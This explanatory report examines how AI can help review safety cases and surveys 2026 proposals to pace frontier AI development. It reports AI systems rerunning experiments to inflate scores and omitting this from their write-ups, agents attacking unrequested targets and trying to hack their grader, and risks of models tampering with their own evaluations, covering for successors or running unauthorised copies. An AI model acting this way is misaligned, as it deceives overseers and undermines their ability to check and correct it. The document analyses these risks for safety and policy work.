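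Savings like this make it possible to look for rare behaviour in a testing window of a few days. The weak point is the four cases the scoring model misses. A larger audit will find more cases of the same kind if the misses are random, but not if the scoring model fails to recognise a certain type of deception. Evaluation awareness is also a problem, because hundreds of scenarios written by one model may all share the same signs that they are tests.

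Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation tools, analyse results and fix faults. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tools meant to measure it. A model could also do similar damage by mistake, for example by altering a test that it had rightly failed. With more time, staff could have used an older model or had a person check each change to the tests.

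### Checking what AI has written

Faster drafting gives reviewers more to read, a problem programmers met first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, each developer was completing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the order. Pull requests are proposed code changes that someone normally reviews before accepting. If the same people reviewed them in the same number of hours, they would have had less than half as long for each.

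The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. It is weaker evidence about safety, because developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem, and dangerous faults can stay hidden for years.

A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked code from writing to release. According to Quartz (2026), it found that AI chat assistants increased the lines of code written by 741%, the code submitted for review by 65% and finished releases by only 20%. Review is probably one reason releases grew so much less than code, though teams also have to test software and decide what to build.

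An AI's work is harder to review if the AI's own account of it is misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. After adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training, Epoch AI found that it achieved 15% of the published method's gain. Fable 5's method achieved none of that gain.

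Fable 5 and Sol both repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. Researchers had to check every result themselves.

A safety test becomes unreliable if an AI reruns it until the model passes and reports only the pass. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, the chance that it passes at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A safety case that reported only the pass would look sound, so reviewers of AI-assisted safety cases need the full record of what the AI ran, as well as its summary. Reading that record takes time, although another model could search it for repeated runs.

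### Whether review can gain on development

AI also speeds up the building of new models, so faster review may not reduce the backlog. If AI makes review r times faster and releases d times more frequent, the review time falls to R/r and the release interval to T/d. One team keeps up only if

R/r ≤ T/d, or r ≥ d × R/T

If a review takes six weeks and a release comes every four, the factor by which review speeds up (r) has to be at least 1.5 times the factor by which releases speed up (d) for the team to review every release. If AI doubles the speed of both, reviews take three weeks and releases come every two, so the team still completes only two reviews for every three releases. If releases sped up by only the 20% that Demirer and colleagues found for chat assistants, review would have to become 1.8 times faster, which looks achievable. But judging by the median interval, Anthropic's releases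 became about five and a half times more frequent between 2023 and 2026, whatever the reasons, and review would have had to speed up by the same factor to cover the same share of releases.

Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, claims that AI could cut the time needed for nuclear licensing reviews by 65% and the labour by up to 77%. A 65% cut would shorten a six-week review to about two weeks. Dave adds that adoption depends on commitment from industry and government, so regulators still have to show that they can achieve these savings.

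AI will not shorten some steps much, such as studies with human participants and waiting for clearance to publish. If AI cannot speed up half of a six-week review, the review will always take at least three weeks. Testing could also become harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

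However, AI could help review gain on development. Developers could give review a larger share of their computing power, and many review tasks suit AI, such as comparing figures with sources, rerunning tests and searching transcripts. Whether review gains on development therefore depends partly on developers' choices, and commercial pressure pushes them towards development.

### Models that assess themselves or their successors

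Two reviewers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the developer's own check and the reviewer's check each miss 10% of serious flaws. The share of flaws that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is 10% and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With no correlation, both miss 1% of flaws. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5%, and with perfect correlation 10%, so the second check adds nothing. A model that reviews a safety case it helped to write, or tests a successor trained in much the same way, could easily have highly correlated mistakes. A misaligned model might also cover for its successor on purpose.

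The reviewer could use a model from another company, but the developer would then have to show confidential material to a rival's system. An older model from the same developer avoids that problem, and people have had longer to find its faults, but it may not be capable enough to detect what a newer model is doing. Proof checkers avoid both problems, but they can check only a narrow set of claims.

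A reviewer can also measure how much an AI assistant misses by planting known flaws in a safety case. If the assistant finds 45 of 50, its true detection rate is probably between about 80% and 98%. The reviewer can then judge how far to trust it on flaws like the planted ones. The assistant may do much worse on dangers nobody thought to plant, so people still need to read part of the case without its help.

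## Waiting periods and pauses: proposals to make development wait for safety work

If review cannot catch up with development, companies or governments could slow development instead. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to impose a waiting period on every frontier developer. Supporters of such measures call them pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing, which means choosing how fast development goes and adjusting the speed as the risks change, from a pause, which stops progress and restarts it later. Leicht expects governments to try pacing before long, but complains that nobody knows what it would involve.

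The main proposals differ in what has to wait and what ends the wait.

| Option | What waits | What ends the wait | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a safety case | Release, internal use or training | The reviewer's decision | The developer keeps waiting |
| Fixed waiting period | Release or internal use | A date | The developer can go ahead |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Future models, which arrive later | A change in the cap | The developer can go ahead |
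| Regular reports | Nothing | Not applicable | The developer carries on |

British offshore platforms follow the first approach, and Anthropic's risk reports follow the last. The 30-day window in the US order is voluntary and sets a maximum, so it is not a fixed waiting period.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei thought this had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the internet.

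Amodei defined pacing as giving companies adequate time to make their models safe and giving outside evaluators time to confirm it, which correspond closely to build time and review time. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much from models too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks. Current models do both, and he argued that an extra year or two of studying them before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

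In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to bring this about, although it still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

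The law would also set a waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. This period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, according to a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and a government agency could later extend it substantially. The rule would not stop the company from selling the model to customers in the meantime.

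### What Anthropic delayed in 2026

Amodei also described four delays that Anthropic had adopted without waiting for a law.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | The filters were not good enough for more capable models |
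| Full internal use of one frontier model | No fixed period | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training | To try out a waiting period |

Amodei's essay announced a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly reports the six weeks as a training delay, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as a pause in releasing Anthropic's latest model. Amodei discussed the paused releases separately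 and did not say how long they would be paused.

The difference matters for safety cases because a release delay can give testers more time with a finished model, while during a training delay there is no new model to test. Anthropic can use the six weeks to protect the weights from theft, improve its training methods and prepare tests, but it will still need time to test the model once it exists.

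Amodei said that no security incident had caused the training delay and that he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Taking these people off other work suggests the company is serious. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this, though the evaluators now working inside the company might be able to.

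The release pause was not yet visible in Anthropic's release dates either. When Amodei published his essay on November 30, the company's last main release had come out 21 days earlier, slightly less than its median interval between releases for the year.

The 14-day wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). METR drafted its review of the Opus 4.6 report in 14 days, so two weeks is enough for an outside reviewer to form a first opinion if it gets the evidence on the first day. Anthropic would then have no time to respond before the wait ended, unless it extended the wait.

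### Counting the days from a filed checkpoint

A waiting period needs a clear starting date, because a developer trains a model gradually and saves many versions, called checkpoints. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the count when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. If the developer changes the weights, the hash changes, so the auditor can check that the version in use is the one whose hash the developer filed.

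Under the proposal, a developer could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until X days after filing. A legislature would set X at perhaps 10 days at first and might raise it to 90. The developer could keep training the checkpoint during the wait, but each later version would need its own filing and waiting period. This would prevent the problem METR had with several OpenAI models, where it tested an early checkpoint and the company released a later one.

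Suppose a developer files a checkpoint every five days and X is 10. Its researchers could always use a version between 10 and 15 days old, so they would lose little. If X were 90, the best version available would be at least three months old.

annawang considered making the developer also wait before training the next checkpoint, but decided against it. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep discovering better training methods during the wait, which could produce a sudden jump in ability when training resumed.

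The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Like Australia's offshore rules, this would stop a developer from avoiding scrutiny through a series of small changes. A developer that wrongly claimed a model wasn't covered would pay a penalty. Models below a fixed level of capability would be exempt.

In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage. A legislative or standards body would then confirm or revoke the exception.

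X would increase over time because some problems take longer to appear as models improve. If a group of agents starts to misbehave only after 20 days of continuous work, testers cannot see the misbehavior during a 10-day wait, however many computers they have.

A waiting period before internal use also addresses a danger that rules that apply only at release do not. Apollo Research points out that, long before its release, a misaligned model could run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor.

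### How much a waiting period slows research

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has modelled how long these measures would delay future AI. In the table below, the estimates for AI research and white-collar work come from Lifland, who works there. The estimates for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

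| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. He assumed the 60 to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he called generous. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with significantly greater abilities, so it would probably slow research less. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

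The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But they can exceed the wait itself, because the effects accumulate. In a simple version, research advances at a speed proportional to the ability of the best model that researchers may use, and that model is L months old. If ability would grow at rate k without a wait, it grows at a lower rate g with one:

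g = k e^(−gL)

If ability doubled every six months without a wait, a two-month wait would stretch the doubling time to 7.3 months, so four doublings would take 29 months instead of 24. A 14-day wait would add just over one month to the 24.

If ability were doubling every month, however, the same two-month wait would stretch the doubling time to two months, halving the growth rate. This rule has the largest effect when progress is fastest. Amodei seems to have had this in mind when he compared the rule to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

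Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September. They estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one.

Lifland's model suggests that delaying pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company would continue its other research. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. By this measure, Anthropic's best-known delay matters much less than its 14-day wait would if the company kept it up for years. But Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve security and alignment, and the model does not measure how much those improved.

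### Capping computing power for AI research

A government could instead limit how much computing power each company spends on making its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In its example, a company cuts research on new capabilities from 64% of its computing power to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and other research rises from 4% to 11%.

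Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by a year. That is about three times the delay Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, though the two estimates don't measure exactly the same event. Larsen and Dean doubt that even a year would be enough, and they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

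A cap would help reviewers by making new models less frequent, though it would not guarantee them a set number of days with each one. If it halved the pace of releases from one model every four weeks to one every eight, a single team could complete a six-week review of each. Some of the freed computing power could also go to safety tests.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare such a cap with a rule that companies may use only models at least X months old for AI research. They find the cap about as good or slightly better. If politics allowed, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while the age rule has more lasting benefits.

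Johnson reports that Amodei is open to a cap but prefers blocking training or deployment until a company's safeguards match its model's abilities. He thinks this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company that needs a reviewer's approval can move faster by doing better safety work, which would gain it nothing under a cap.

### Objections to waiting for a safety case

Amodei's preferred approach is close to what its critics call safety-case-based pacing, in which a company must convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control, or else halt development. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) supports slowing AI development but thinks this approach would fail.

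He argues that deployment is the wrong place to intervene. Thieves could steal a company's training methods or an unreleased model, and a rule that checks only deployments would not prevent this. A company that waits for an unacceptable safety case before stopping could also stop too late. And if companies merely promise to stop when things become dangerous, other companies and countries have little reason to believe them.

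These objections apply mainly to a narrow version of the rule. Safety cases in older industries begin at the design stage, and a broader rule could require a frontier developer to have one accepted before it starts training. The case could include claims about security. Amodei's proposal for risk assessments before training and internal use is a step toward such a requirement.

Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues said much the same about full safety cases. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to agree. Westover expects that dangerous models would then go ahead with official approval. He also worries that auditors could favour some companies, because it is hard to write a standard for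 such complicated arguments.

Part of the difficulty is how strong the evidence must be. Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that a model is not scheming against its developer, or odds of 4 to 1. A high-assurance case might need to reduce the chance of scheming to 0.25%, or odds of about 400 to 1 against scheming. The new evidence would therefore have to be 100 times as likely if the model were not scheming as if it were.

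If a model passes a test that every safe model passes and nine out of ten scheming models fail, the odds that it is safe rise tenfold, to 40 to 1. Two such tests would be enough if their errors were independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the other too. Researchers may eventually find better evidence, for instance by looking inside models, but a company whose models are improving every month may not wait for it.

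If companies cannot make high-assurance safety cases, a strict reviewer would stop development indefinitely. Westover worries, to a lesser extent, that a long halt could let an adversary build powerful AI first. A lenient reviewer would accept weaker arguments, and commercial pressure makes this more likely.

Westover would start with simpler limits, such as letting companies use only models at least six months old for AI research, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk. A fixed limit is much easier to write into law than a standard for safety cases. But a dangerous model is still dangerous after six months. Someone has to decide at the end of the wait whether the model is safe enough, and people may not have learned how to judge that by then.

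### Rushed work before a release

Making a release wait for safety work can make that work worse. AI companies are usually in a hurry to release, and everyone involved will push to remove whatever is delaying the launch. Safety researchers may then drop more useful work to write a poor document quickly. Anthropic lengthened its evaluation schedule in 2024 to avoid this kind of rush.

One alternative, similar to Anthropic's risk reports, is to require a report every three months, or within a month of each release. But this relies on evidence about an earlier model to justify a later one. This approach works only if models improve gradually and safeguards have some margin, ideally enough for any model the company is likely to train in the next six months. At Anthropic's average pace in 2026, six months covers about six releases. If AI makes research much faster, a margin that large may become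 impossible.

This is a strong argument against writing a long safety case in the last few weeks before launch, but a weaker one against testing then, because earlier evidence cannot reveal an ability that first appears in the new model. A fixed minimum wait would reduce the rush, because the company could not launch earlier by finishing the tests sooner. This would work only if the wait were long enough for the tests.

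### Delaying only the public release

A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it to build the next one. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, 105 days later, on June 9. If the company's research speeds up during such a gap, its private models could become far more capable than any model outsiders can examine.

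*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that governments and companies should delay public release only if they also delay development and internal use. A misaligned model that automates AI research could pass its goals to its successors, so it may be too late to intervene by the time a dangerous successor is ready for release. The essay accepts that delaying release probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term, and presents its conclusions as tentative.

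In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes changing Amodei's waiting period so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Companies would have to finish their safeguards before the 90 days could begin. Reviewers would also have evidence from ordinary use, the kind of evidence that made METR more confident about Opus 4.6.

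Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to build the next generation of AI, because the safeguards needed for release are a subset of those needed for self-improvement. This seems to go too far, because a model might behave well with a company's own researchers but still explain to a terrorist how to make a weapon. A rule that required public use could push a company to release that model before its filters were ready. Patel would allow companies time to prepare safeguards, but they would be racing to start the 90 days.

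### The competitive cost of waiting alone

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a 6 to 12 month lead, although Lifland's estimate suggests the real loss of progress is much smaller. A company that held back every release until a reviewer accepted its safety case would also lose sales.

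A second commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, explains why a company worried about disaster might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it reaches the most powerful AI first, but only 60% if a rival does. If it has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. Waiting might raise the 80% to 90% but reduce the company's chance of being first to 30%. The overall chance would then be 69% (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60%), slightly lower than if it had not waited.

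If its rivals waited too, the company would keep its even chance of being first. If its system had a 90% chance of being safe and its rivals' systems had a 70% chance, the overall chance of a good outcome would be 80%. These numbers are invented, and a company can easily overestimate how much safer it is than its rivals, but the example shows why Amodei wants rules for the whole industry.

Companies could agree to slow down together, but Amodei said in September that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid this problem. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government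 to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he doubts Amodei's claim that a leading company does more good by setting an example than harm by speeding up the race.

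Lifland and colleagues argue that an American law slowing AI development would indirectly slow Chinese developers too, because they train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. For this reason, Westover thinks the American lead is larger than it looks. How much larger depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying, which is hard to measure. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States can take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

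The American lead over China limits how long American companies could wait. A 90-day wait, or even a year gained through a cap on computing power, might fit within it. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.
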